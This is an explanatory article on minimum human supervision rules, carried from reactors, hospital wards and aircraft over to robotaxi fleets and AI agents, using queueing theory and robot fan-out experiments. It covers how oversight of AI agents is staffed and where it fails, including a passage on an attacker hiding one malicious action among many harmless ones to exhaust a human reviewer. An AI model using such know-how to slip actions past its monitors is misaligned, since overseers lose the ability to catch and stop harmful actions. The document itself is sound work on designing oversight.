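# Minimum human supervision requirements for autonomous and multi-agent AI systems

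## What a minimum supervisor rule is

A minimum supervisor rule is a legal requirement that a minimum number of people be on duty to oversee a system that otherwise runs by itself, or other work in which a lapse can kill. A supervisor here is anyone on duty who can inspect, advise, correct or stop the system, whatever their job title. Regulators wrote such rules for reactors, aircraft cabins and hospital wards long before they wrote them for self-driving cars.

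The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a company that runs fully driverless taxis to have at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles, whatever the cars are doing. In the United States, a company that wants to build a new type of reactor may propose its own crew size, but it must then show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by workload analysis and validation tests, that the crew can keep the plant safe. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) sets out this procedure. The required crew size differs from plant to plant and is not known until the analysis is done.

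### The forms these rules take

The simplest form is a presence rule, which requires at least one person to be there. Chinese self-driving buses, for example, must carry one driver or safety officer. A presence rule can require more staff than the number it states. When the NRC began to require one senior operator in the control room at all times, it estimated that each site would need at least two, because the shift supervisor also had to be free to walk around the plant.

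A fixed crew rule goes further and sets the number and the posts for every shift, as the NRC did in 1983 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Under a ratio, the required number of supervisors grows with the number of people or systems they supervise. *Nursing Service Staff* (2003), California's hospital regulation, requires one nurse for every two patients in critical care and allows more patients per nurse on calmer wards. Fixed crews and ratios are both fixed minimums, since neither changes with the workload.

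A cap on simultaneous tasks limits how many one person may take on at once. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays a doctor for the "medical direction" of at most four anaesthetics at the same time, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for payment*. Beyond four, the doctor's role becomes "medical supervision", the term used in *Anesthesia and Pain Management* by the Medicare contractor Noridian, and the fee drops. This cap is weaker than a ban because it reduces the doctor's fee but does not forbid a fifth case.

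Load-based rules set staffing by supervisors' workload, measured by requests per hour, minutes per request, or how ill the patients are. California uses one in addition to its ratio. Each hospital must score its patients' needs each shift and add staff above the ratio when the scores show a need for more.

Under validated staffing, the method used for American reactors, the operator proposes a number of staff and shows in tests of demanding scenarios that it is enough. Reviewers examine the plant's operating conditions, task analysis and job definitions before the NRC's last step, validation of the staffing plan. Once the plan is approved, the licensee must maintain the staffing it specifies, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Validation therefore changes who proposes the number and on what evidence, but the approved number does not vary with the day's work.

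Some laws require human oversight but don't specify how many supervisors are needed. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to competent people with training and authority. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call this a "light-touch approach" in *Regulating AI Agents*. The company decides how many people to assign and for how many systems.

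### What the number counts

A company can count either side of a ratio in several ways. Suppose a company owns 60 robotaxis, employs 20 remote officers and reports a ratio of one to three. The service runs day and night, and filling one post around the clock takes about five people after allowing for days off, leave and training (the NRC's acceptance criteria for large reactors likewise include enough licensed staff for five shift rotations). That leaves four officers on duty at any hour, one of whom spends the shift on passengers' complaints. At the evening peak, 48 cars are on the road and the other 12 are charging. The active cars are split evenly between two cities, and officers can help only in the city whose streets they know. Two of the three free officers cover the 24 cars in one city, and the third covers the 24 in the other.

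| What the company counts | Officers | Vehicles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff employed, vehicles owned | 20 | 60 | 1:3 |
| Staff on duty, vehicles owned | 4 | 60 | 1:15 |
| Staff on duty, vehicles on the road | 4 | 48 | 1:12 |
| Staff on duty without other work, vehicles on the road | 3 | 48 | 1:16 |
| The same, in the city with one officer | 1 | 24 | 1:24 |

On the strictest reading, which requires free officers on duty in each city, the company would need 16 people at their desks during the peak to reach one to three. Keeping that many on duty all day would require about 80 people on the payroll, and the company employs 20. The difference between these readings is far larger than the difference between one to three and one to five, the ratios people are likely to argue over.

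The Chinese guidelines do not specify whether the officers must be on duty or merely employed, whether parked vehicles count, or whether an officer may have other duties. Local authorities may impose stricter requirements, so a city could decide these points itself.

Regulators have had time to close such gaps in older rules. In California's hospitals, only nurses who give direct care count towards the nurse-to-patient ratio. The emergency department's triage nurse and the nurse who answers the ambulance radio do not count, even though both may help with patients in quiet moments. Hospitals may not average the ratio across a shift or a ward. The California Department of Public Health's *Emergency Regulations for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* (2025) also require a nurse counted in the ratio to be "awake and on duty in the hospital".

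A minimum set as an average can allow uneven coverage. California requires nursing homes to provide 3.5 hours of direct care per patient per day, but the California Department of Public Health cautions that this does not ensure 3.5 hours for any given patient, because the figure is total hours divided by the average number of patients. A home could meet the requirement with many staff during the day and few at night.

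The choice of what to count on the other side of the ratio matters as much. US airlines must provide two flight attendants for the first 100 seats and one more for each further 50 or part of 50, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). A parallel rule in the general operating regulations, which the flight-training site Angle of Attack reproduces in *Flight Attendant Requirements*, has the same steps but counts passengers on board. An aircraft with 180 seats and 90 passengers would need four attendants under the first rule and two under the second. The number of seats is a cruder measure of how many people may need help evacuating, but an inspector can check it at any time and it does not change as passengers board.

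### Monitoring, answering and approving

A headcount buys something different depending on what the supervisors do all day.

Some supervisors monitor continuously, watching for trouble that the system may not warn them about. Adding people allows each system to get more attention. An officer who watches three video feeds can give each one a third of the shift at best, and a fourth feed reduces that share even on a day when nothing happens. In the US, the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough staff to "continually monitor" even reactors designed to contain an accident without an operator's help. Understaffed monitoring can go unnoticed until something breaks, because a shift with a missed sign of trouble looks the same as a quiet one.

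Other supervisors wait for the system to call, as when a robotaxi that cannot make sense of a road closure stops and asks for help. More staff then means shorter waits, and the number of vehicles matters much less than how often they call and how long each call takes. Three cars that each call every ten minutes make 432 calls a day, while thirty cars that each call once a day make only 30. The tolerable wait depends on the response deadline, the time within which a human must answer to prevent harm or to allow someone to undo an action. The NRC has accepted ten minutes for an off-site engineer who advises a reactor crew, but a car stopped on a railway crossing needs an answer sooner. A good safe fallback, meaning whatever the system does when no human answers, such as parking or refusing the action, extends the deadline and so reduces the staff needed. All of this assumes that the system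 can tell when it is in difficulty. If it cannot, it will not call, and the supervisors will not know to intervene.

Approval is a third kind of work, in which the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Adding people allows more time per decision or a second opinion. The privacy association IAPP reports in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that, under the Act, two people should verify a match from a biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. This minimum is fixed per decision, so a company can comply even as its checks get worse. If the number of matches doubles and the same two people check them, each match gets half the time. Software agents make this worse. Gardhouse and her co-authors point out that agents can act at superhuman speed and scale, often alongside other agents, which makes real-time monitoring and override difficult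 in practice. A person who must approve every step either slows the agent to human pace, which removes much of the reason for having it, or starts approving steps without checking them.

In practice one person often holds two of these jobs, and a headcount does not show the conflict between them. The NRC warns its reviewers that a senior operator responsible for keeping an overview of the plant will do this less well if also given controls to operate. Similarly, under the Medicare Carriers Manual, a doctor who performs other services while directing several anaesthetics is paid at the lower rate, even with four cases or fewer.

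### Four tests for a safety floor

A safety floor is a level below which harm rises, and which the rule in fact prevents operators from going below. A number in a regulation is not a floor merely because the regulator calls it a minimum. Four questions settle whether it is one:

- Does harm rise when staffing falls below the number?
- Does the rule change how many people are actually on duty?
- Does the number hold in a surge?
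- Do operators treat the minimum as the target?

Good evidence on whether thin staffing causes harm is hard to get. Sensible operators staff thinly where the work is easy, so raw records can make thin staffing look safe. The records can also make it look dangerous if badly run companies are the ones that cut staff. The useful comparisons come from experiments, or from changes in law that altered staffing for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the work. Harm may also rise gradually, with no sudden increase at three vehicles per supervisor or at six. In that case, data alone cannot settle the number, and the regulator has to make a judgement about cost.

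A minimum supervisor rule has no effect on staffing if every operator already exceeds the minimum, and it may have none if no one inspects. California requires hospitals to record, for each shift, the staff required under their scoring system, the staff they provided, and the difference. Without similar records for remote supervisors, nobody could tell whether a robotaxi ratio had added any staff.

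A surge happens when a single cause, such as a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, makes many systems send more requests at once. Ratios don't account for such shared causes. Regulators also tend to relax staffing rules during surges, perhaps because they have little choice. When a healthcare emergency changes the number of patients on a ward, a Californian hospital must show only that it made prompt efforts to maintain the required staffing level. During the 2020 pandemic, the NRC offered exemptions from its limits on working hours to plants whose staffing the virus had affected, so that a plant could keep a full crew on shift by using more tired people. Hospitals can maintain a ratio in a similar way, by having the charge nurse, who coordinates the ward, look after patients. The California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022)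 record that some hospitals decided against this because they needed those nurses to keep assessing the "big picture".

The last question matters because a minimum can pull staffing down as well as up. A company that used to have one officer for two cars may read a legal ratio of one to three as permission to give each officer a third car. California's regulation describes its ratios as a minimum and requires hospitals to add staff when patients need it, but hospitals have a financial reason to decide that patients seldom do. US aviation law guards against this kind of reduction. If an airline uses more cabin attendants in its evacuation demonstration than its number of seats requires, the larger crew affects the number it must carry afterwards, so it cannot pass the test with extra attendants and then fly with the minimum.

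### The case for each side

A fixed number is useful because an outsider can check it, though only if the rule defines what to count. An inspector can visit a remote operations centre at any hour, count the people and active vehicles, and know whether the company complies, without seeing its software or statistics. A fixed number is also hard to weaken, because a manager under pressure to cut costs cannot commission a model to justify two people where the law requires three. Competitors must meet the same minimum, so no company gains by being the first to cut.

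However, a fixed number suits only the conditions its drafters had in mind. The NRC acknowledges this problem with its own crew sizes, which it based on large light-water reactors and which "could require too many or too few operators" at plants of a different design. Driving software changes far faster than reactors do. Under a rule of one supervisor for every three cars, a company needs the same number of supervisors whether each car requests help every hour or once a week, so it saves nothing on supervisors by making its cars more reliable.

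A load-based rule would reward that improvement and require more people when the work grew. Its weakness is that it relies on measurements the operator controls. The company decides what counts as a request and times its own staff. Most awkwardly, it also sets the threshold at which a car asks for help. If the company raises that threshold, the recorded load and the required staffing both fall, even if the cars need as much help as before. The operator has even more discretion where the law names a need but no way to measure it. Consumer Voice (2024), an advocacy group for people in long-term care, objected that US federal regulation required nursing homes to have "sufficient" nursing staff without defining the word. Validated staffing solves part of this problem because the regulator sees the tests, but the choice of test scenarios is still open to dispute.

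A regulator can combine several forms of the rule. California requires psychiatric hospitals to have a registered nurse awake at all times and one licensed nurse for every six adult patients, and it caps how many patients one registered nurse may assess in a shift. Hospitals must also add staff according to patients' needs and have their method for judging those needs checked every year. The state may order a hospital to add more. The ratio still protects patients if the hospital misjudges their needs, while the assessment provides for more staff on wards where one nurse for six patients is too few. Inspectors therefore have to judge the assessment as well as count staff.

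## What queueing theory predicts about supervisor numbers

Queueing theory can estimate how many supervisors are needed to answer requests for help from a fleet. Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the mathematics in the early twentieth century for the Copenhagen telephone exchange, and call centres still use his formula to plan shifts. It works equally well for requests from robotaxis or software agents. It does not apply to supervisors who watch continuously, because they have no queue of requests.

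### From requests to waiting times

Suppose a company has 40 robotaxis and one supervisor, each car sends a help request once an hour on average, and each request takes the supervisor an average of one minute.

Forty one-minute requests an hour create 40 minutes of work, or two-thirds of one person's time. This is the offered load, which engineers measure in erlangs. One erlang is enough work to occupy one person without a break, so the load here is two-thirds of an erlang. Utilisation, the share of a supervisor's time taken up by work that demands attention, is the offered load divided by the number of supervisors. With one supervisor, it is 67%.

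Utilisation has to stay below 100%. Otherwise work arrives at least as fast as people can do it, and the queue keeps growing. If each car needs one minute of help per hour, one supervisor cannot serve more than 60 cars. The fan-out equation used in robotics gives a similar limit. In practice this limit is far too high, because at 99% utilisation cars would wait more than an hour and a half for help on average.

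Cars have to wait even at 67%, because requests come unevenly. Two may arrive in the same minute and none in the next five, and the supervisor cannot save up the idle minutes. The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a request finds every supervisor busy. It assumes that requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, that most are short while a few take several times the average, and that any free supervisor can take any request. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. For an offered load A and N supervisors:

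chance of waiting = T / (S + T)

T = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

S = 1 + A + A^2/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)!

Here N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. T represents the times when every supervisor is busy, and S the times when at least one is free. The mean wait follows from the chance of waiting:

mean wait = chance of waiting × handling time / (N − A)

With one supervisor, the chance of waiting equals the utilisation, so two cars in three have to wait. The mean wait, including cars that do not wait, is 2/3 × 1 minute / (1/3), or two minutes. If the company adds a second supervisor, T is 1/3 and S is 5/3. The chance of waiting falls to one in six, and the mean wait falls to 7.5 seconds, a sixteenth of the wait with one supervisor.

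### Larger fleets need fewer supervisors per car

Suppose instead that the company has ten depots, each with 40 cars and one supervisor, and connects them so that any supervisor can answer any car. The ratio is still 1:40 and each supervisor is as busy as before, but the mean wait falls from two minutes to about three seconds. When the depots were separate, a car could wait for its own supervisor while supervisors at other depots sat idle. Now it waits only if all ten are busy, which happens about one time in six.

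A small fleet needs many more supervisors relative to its size than a large one does to offer the same service. The table shows how many supervisors would keep the chance of waiting at around one in six.

| Cars | Supervisors | Ratio | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1:20 | 33% | 17% | 7.5 seconds |
| 400 | 10 | 1:40 | 67% | 17% | 3 seconds |
| 4,000 | 77 | 1:52 | 87% | 15% | 1 second |

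Random peaks and lulls partly cancel out in a larger fleet. The spare capacity needed to absorb the peaks grows roughly with the square root of the load, so a fleet with a hundred times as many cars needs only about eight times as many spare supervisors.

No single ratio suits all three fleets. Under a 1:40 rule, the smallest company's passengers could wait two minutes on average, while the largest company would have to put 100 people on duty when 77 would be enough. A 1:20 rule chosen to protect the smallest company's passengers would require the largest to employ 200 people per shift.

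These savings depend on supervisors being interchangeable. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models AI tasks sent to a pool of human experts, assumes that every expert can do every task. Its results also extend to "nested" skills, where a senior expert can do everything a junior one can. Officers who know the streets of only one city fit neither case. If the ten supervisors could each help in only one of ten cities, the mean wait would go back to two minutes.

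### When cars ask more often

Erlang C assumes an endless supply of callers, but a real fleet is finite, and a car already waiting for help does not make a second request. The finite-source model accounts for this by lowering the request rate as more cars stop. It is also called the machine interference model, because one of its uses was to work out how many machines a factory worker could tend. For 40 cars and one supervisor, it gives a mean wait of about a minute and a half, compared with two minutes under Erlang C. For 400 cars and ten supervisors, the mean waits under the two models differ by half a second.

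The choice of model matters far more when the supervisors are overloaded. Suppose roadworks across the city double the request rate of the 400 cars, so that each needs help every half-hour. The offered load rises to 13.3 erlangs, which is more than the ten supervisors can handle, and Erlang C predicts only that the queue will grow forever.

In the finite-source model, the queue does stop growing, but only because a quarter of the fleet is standing still. Ten supervisors can finish ten requests a minute, which is as many as 300 moving cars generate. Of the 100 stopped cars, ten are being helped by a supervisor and 90 are waiting, for about nine minutes each. The ratio is still 1:40, so an inspector who counted only supervisors and cars would find the company compliant.

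Waits lengthen sharply before the system reaches that point. Under the Erlang C formula, a 20% rise in requests increases the mean wait from 3 seconds to 12, and a 35% rise increases it to 40. A company that runs its supervisors at 67% utilisation therefore has less spare capacity than it may seem to have.

The request rate is harder to estimate for software agents because it depends on how much work they do. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates coding agents that raise questions in proportion to the work they complete, and more often as technical debt from earlier shortcuts in the code builds up. A team that switches to faster agents could therefore have to answer many more questions an hour, even with the same number of agents and people.

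### Requests that arrive together

Both models assume that cars request help independently of one another. That is reasonable if the usual cause is a badly parked van, but wrong during a surge in requests like the one in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Similarly, if a hundred software agents depend on one login service, they may all request help within seconds of its failure.

If half the cars in each fleet in the table ask for help at the same moment, and each request takes a minute, the 40-car company needs ten minutes to deal with them all, the 400-car company needs 20 and the 4,000-car company needs 26. New requests from the remaining cars would add to these times. The largest fleet has the shortest waits on an ordinary day but takes longest to clear the surge. It is efficient because its supervisors have little idle time, so it has less spare capacity per car to handle a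 surge.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) shows mathematically that a service receiving large batches of requests can have low utilisation and still keep people waiting, so average workload is a poor guide to whether it has enough staff. The number of spare staff it needs rises in proportion to batch size, and the square-root saving from pooling disappears. In the paper's model of remote support for driverless cars, a single car can create a batch because its software simulates several possible futures and sends each to a different person. The paper also uses data from Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City and finds that the tracing agency gained significantly from staffing above national recommendations.

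This result partly supports regulators' use of the fixed ratio. If a surge affects the same share of every fleet, the number of supervisors needed to handle it is proportional to fleet size. To handle requests from half its cars within five minutes, at one minute each, a company needs one supervisor for every ten cars, whether it has 40 cars or 4,000. However, those supervisors would spend only 17% of an ordinary hour answering requests. The ratio would also change with the share of cars affected, the handling time or the deadline, and handling times may well rise in an unprecedented emergency.

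Some surges are too large for any plausible workforce. Goodall imagines a United States in which automated cars do all the driving and each needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. According to the Erlang C formula, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country, with about 12 million vehicles on the road at any moment. But if an emergency lockdown stopped the 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston, helping them all at once would take almost eight times that many operators. Even if all 19,072 were on duty and helped nobody else, the last passengers would wait more than half an hour at five minutes per car. In events this large, a safe place for the car to stop matters more than the number of operators on duty.

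### Waiting times and deadlines

Several 2026 papers apply these ideas to AI oversight. They are models and proposals, and none of the results below comes from observing reviewers at work.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a way to control software agents that holds back certain kinds of proposed action and sends them to an operator. Each kind has a "reversibility window", the time within which someone can still undo the action without compounding the harm. Besanson uses Erlang C to find the mean wait for an operator. If that wait exceeds the window, human oversight is only nominal, and the designer must hire more operators, change which actions go to them or block those actions outright.

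In Besanson's worked example, an agent that wants to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more must wait for a manager's decision. If no decision comes within 600 seconds, the software refuses the order. SARC requires this default denial whenever no operator can answer in time. Approving by default would remove the human check when operators were busiest. Default denial also gives the company a reason to fix a staff shortage, because the shortage loses it business. Default denial is harder for a car in traffic, because pulling over takes time and somewhere to stop.

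The mean wait can be within a deadline even when many requests miss it. The lone supervisor with 40 cars has a mean wait of two minutes, which is within a three-minute deadline, but by the same formula about a quarter of requests would wait longer than three minutes. In the pool of ten supervisors with 400 cars, only about one request in 160 waits more than a minute, but the fleet makes 400 requests an hour, so two or three cars an hour wait that long. A rule that limited the share of late answers would protect people better than one that limited the mean wait.

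Besanson also points out that a company cannot decide separately how often its agents should ask and how many people should answer. Each change that makes the agents ask more often lengthens the wait, and steeply so when operators are already busy. This sits awkwardly with one of the paper's own remedies for slow answers, which is to tighten the rule that triggers a request. Tightening may bring a request forward, but it also produces more of them. (Besanson defines the request rate per agent, so a company with many agents must add their rates together before using the formula.)

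The more promising remedy is to have agents anticipate the rules and stop proposing actions that need approval. Besanson argues that when the queue is saturated, halving the number of requests can help more than hiring. In the robotaxi example, after the request rate doubled, the 400-car company could return to a one-in-six chance of waiting by halving the rate or by employing 18 supervisors per shift instead of ten.

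For delays without a sharp deadline, *Operating Imperfect AI* gives the queue a running cost, such as breaches of service agreements and lost customers. This cost rises with the queue's length, and each extra task adds at least as much as the one before. The approach suits a business deciding how many reviewers are worth paying for, but it is less suited to a safety rule because it allows a company to accept a dangerous delay if avoiding it costs too much.

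### Review time and rework

All these calculations need a handling time, and when people review an AI's work it is easy to leave some of it out. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that can either do each task by hand or review a draft by an AI. Some errors escape review and come back later as extra work. The AI can relieve an overloaded team only if

review time + (chance that an error escapes × mean time to repair it) < time to do the task by hand

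In one illustration, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing the AI's draft takes half an hour, but errors get past review in 15% of cases, and each of those cases adds about two hours and 20 minutes of work. The average handling time is therefore 51 minutes, so the AI saves nine minutes per task. A manager who counted only the review time would employ about 40% too few people.

Even a real saving may be too small to stop the queue from growing. If this team receives 10% more tasks than it can do by hand, then by Bartolucci and Vivo's formula it must pass at least 61% of all its tasks through the AI to keep up.

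Rework also makes handling times less predictable, which by itself lengthens the queue. Most drafts take half an hour, but the occasional one that comes back for rework delays every task behind it. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait in this example is 33 minutes when the team works by hand and 42 minutes when it uses the AI, even though the AI reduces the average work per task. The AI shortens the wait only when working by hand would keep the team busy more than about three-quarters of the time.

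A company may not notice any of this if customers, auditors or another department repair the damage from its errors. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the AI then looks cheaper than it is. A load-based staffing rule would also miss this repair work if it counted only the minutes that reviewers spend on their first look.

The length of a review also depends on the queue. A minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so in this model a sensible reviewer skips drafts that look safe enough, and skips more of them as the pressure rises. Bartolucci and Vivo compare an ordinary flow of drafts with one in which risky drafts are more common. The reviewer skips drafts with less than an 11% apparent chance of error in the ordinary flow, and the cut-off rises to 33% in the riskier one. Scrutiny therefore falls as the work becomes more dangerous, even if the reviewer is neither lazy nor too trusting.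 A regulator who looked only at waiting times might not notice that the queue was moving well because reviewers were reading little.

### Fatigue and caps on review

Erlang's model assumes that operators never tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who does. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, weighted towards difficult cases, and labelled each by its danger. Simple rules and a language model then scored the actions for risk, and the simulated human reviewed those above a chosen score. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

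Under these assumptions, sending the reviewer only the riskier actions can be safer than sending everything. A reviewer who can handle 25 actions before tiring lets through 57% of the dangerous ones when asked to check all 125. If the software sends only the riskiest 64% of actions, the share of dangerous actions that get through falls to 42%, including those the software approves itself. For a reviewer who tires after 50 actions, the share is 39% with full review and 22% at the best setting.

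An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the software sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the attacker a 40% chance of success. When it sends 26%, the attack starts to work only after the attacker has added about 100.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no one has fitted to real people. The curve also has no term for rest. More important for staffing, the simulation has only one reviewer. If five people with the same capacity each reviewed 25 actions, none would tire, and together they would catch every dangerous action. Requesting more human review reduces safety in this model only because the number of reviewers is fixed. The result supports limiting reviews per person at least as strongly as it supports requesting fewer reviews.

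*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a weekly limit on review work at patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which face a growing volume of AI-assisted submissions. Each institution would cap the total time its reviewers spend each week, at 100 hours for example, using its own records to keep the workload below the level at which mistakes start to increase. Work left over at the end of the week would wait until the next.

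The cap protects the reviewers' attention but makes people wait longer. If submissions bring 120 hours of work a week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week and after a year exceeds ten weeks' work. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito describes the underlying theory as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its pessimistic prediction depends on the assumption that the institution can't control how much people submit.

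A company that runs its own agents does have that control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer, which varies with the risk of the actions. When the load exceeds the maximum, the company must slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers. For a robotaxi company, the equivalent would be to take cars off the road when the queue for help grows too long.

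### The numbers theory needs

The number of supervisors a staffing formula predicts depends on the request rate and handling time, and plausible values for these differ enormously. Goodall's figure of one request in 397 hours is the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged from automated driving in California in 2018, which is only a rough proxy for how often a driverless car asks for help. If cars did ask at that rate, an officer with three cars, the most the Chinese guidelines allow, would spend about 18 seconds of an eight-hour shift answering requests. If each car asked once an hour and needed a minute of help, the officer would spend 24 minutes. If each car asked every ten minutes and needed two minutes of help, the officer would spend nearly five hours, and three cars would be close to the most one person could safely handle. Only operating records can show whether the three-car limit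 is very wasteful or barely adequate.

A queueing model counts a request as finished when the supervisor moves on to the next, so it doesn't measure the quality of the answer. A supervisor who gives a careless answer in 20 seconds shortens the queue and lowers the measured load, which makes a smaller staff look sufficient. To guard against this, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known errors among the approvals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If a company cut its staff and waits stayed short, a fall in that catch rate could be the only sign that it had cut too many people.

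## Experiments with one person supervising many robots

Queueing formulas take the request rate and the handling time as given. Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have tried to measure both by putting one person in charge of a team of robots, usually simulated, and adding robots until the person could not keep up. They call the number of robots one person can operate effectively the fan-out.

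### The fan-out equation

Suppose a robot can work alone for nine minutes, and a person must then spend one minute giving it new instructions. While that robot works, the person has time to instruct nine others, so the fan-out is ten. In general,

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long the robot can work without attention, and interaction time is how long a person takes to attend to it. A robotaxi that drove for 59 minutes and then needed one minute of help would have a fan-out of 60, the same limit that the offered load gives.

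*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) used a version of fan-out that divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not the user is watching it. A car moves the whole time its driver is steering and very little afterwards, so its fan-out is one. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

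The researchers had first tried to measure neglect time directly, by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The measured times were too long because real users turned a robot round as soon as they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave only short errands to robots they did not trust.

The main experiments were races through simulated mazes. Some of the paid students in the early sessions had not tried very hard, so Olsen and Wood put eight people in a room, offered prizes, and got much higher scores. Each person had 18 robots and had to find ten hidden targets. Fan-out was the average number of robots moving at once.

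| Type of robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and carries on | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way round | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Smarter robots, an easier maze and a bigger screen each raised the fan-out, and together they raised it from about one robot to nine. Higher speed lowered it. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one robot going all the time. Any single ratio of people to robots would have been far too strict for some versions of the task and far too lax for others.

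Olsen and Wood could not time users' thinking, so they calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by the measured fan-out. The result was about the same for all three types of robot, which they took as support for their equation. This test is weaker than it looks, because the number of robots moving equals the rate of commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot moving, so the division just gives the average time between commands. The races show only that people issued commands at about the same rate with each type of robot.

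### Time spent waiting for attention

The equation is exact only if each robot needs help just as the person finishes with the previous one. If the times vary at random, each of the ten robots in the example waits an average of two minutes in the finite-source queueing model, even though the person is idle a sixth of the time.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe a correction that Cummings had worked out earlier with a colleague:

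fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and time lost because the person has not noticed that a robot needs help. A two-minute wait reduces the fan-out in the example from ten to four. But four robots would wait only about 20 seconds each, and a 20-second wait gives a fan-out of nearly eight. The wait and the fan-out are consistent at about six robots, which wait about 43 seconds each. The correction therefore needs a wait measured with roughly the number of robots the equation is meant to predict, and a company planning to expand its fleet does not have that measurement yet.

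### Output and losses

Crandall and Cummings tested the equations on 12 people, ten of them students, who sent simulated robots into an unfamiliar maze to fetch objects. To pick up an object, the person had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for examining a robot's camera images. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robot still inside. Every participant did one session with each team size: two, four, six and eight robots.

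People collected more objects as their teams grew to six robots, but the number levelled off after that. With six robots they collected only about three more objects than with two, although the larger teams reached objects deeper in the maze. People with six or eight robots also lost significantly more robots than people with two or four, because they misjudged how long the robots would take to get out or had too many still working near the end.

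The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost, and it was highest with four to six robots. If each lost robot had subtracted ten points instead of one, the best team would probably have had no more than four. A company that staffed for maximum output would have chosen a team size at which losses had already risen, which is a reason for a regulator not to treat fan-out as a safe ratio.

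The experiment also showed why trials with few robots mislead. People with two robots rerouted them whenever they seemed to behave oddly, while people with eight left them alone for much longer. The uncorrected equation therefore gave a much lower fan-out for the two-robot sessions than for the eight-robot ones. With waiting time included, the predictions were steadier but too low. None of the four methods Crandall and Cummings tried predicted the observed fan-out consistently. A trial with two cars per officer would probably be an equally poor guide to how the same officer would manage ten.

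People also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the team grew. The Erlang formula does not account for this kind of mistake. A supervisor who spends a minute on a car that could have waited, while another car blocks a junction, has the same utilisation as one who chose correctly.

### Two people sharing the robots

Adding a second supervisor may be worthwhile even if it increases output only slightly. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs. In half the sessions, participants used six simulated robots to search five buildings for bombs. In the other half, they also had eight mine-sweeping robots for the ground outside.

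In the first 20 minutes, people working alone found an average of five of the 12 bombs, and pairs found about seven. The number of robots in use rose only from 3.5 to 4.4, which Whetten and colleagues attribute to task saturation, since five buildings did not have room for many more useful searchers. With only eight individuals and eight pairs in this half of the experiment, the figures are too uncertain to show how much the second person added.

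The second person added even less to the search for mines. People working alone found 28 of the 65, and pairs found about 30. Most mines lay near the entrances to buildings, so people found the easy and important ones first, and the rest were scattered and harder to find. Whetten and colleagues call this task diffusion. Pairs in which one member concentrated on the mines found more than pairs that shared the work evenly.

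Adding a second person did free up attention. A simulated commander sent questions throughout the search, and in the harder version each member of a pair answered 42% more of them than a person working alone. Members of pairs also reported less mental effort and 27% less time pressure. An employer who counted only bombs and mines might well have decided that one person was enough. The experiment did not include a surge in workload, when the spare attention would matter more than the extra two mines.

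The limits on output come from the search task and would not carry over to a robotaxi fleet, where an operator has to respond to each stopped car no matter how many others have already been handled. The ease of cooperation may not carry over either, because nine of the pairs were married couples and the other seven were friends.

Whetten and colleagues then simulated operators with free time. In their model, a robot's performance improves while an operator attends to it and declines otherwise, and total performance was best when operators had about half their time free. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one operator with ten, even after the model deducted 20% for communication. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of one half depends on the chosen settings, and a model in which extra attention improves performance was likely from the start to favour spare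 time. Still, the result is consistent with the finding from the queueing models that full utilisation is a bad target.

### Robots that people check too soon

Olsen and Wood's trouble with neglect time affected every later use of the equation. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can actually work alone and how long the human thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the human's estimate becomes less accurate. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage.

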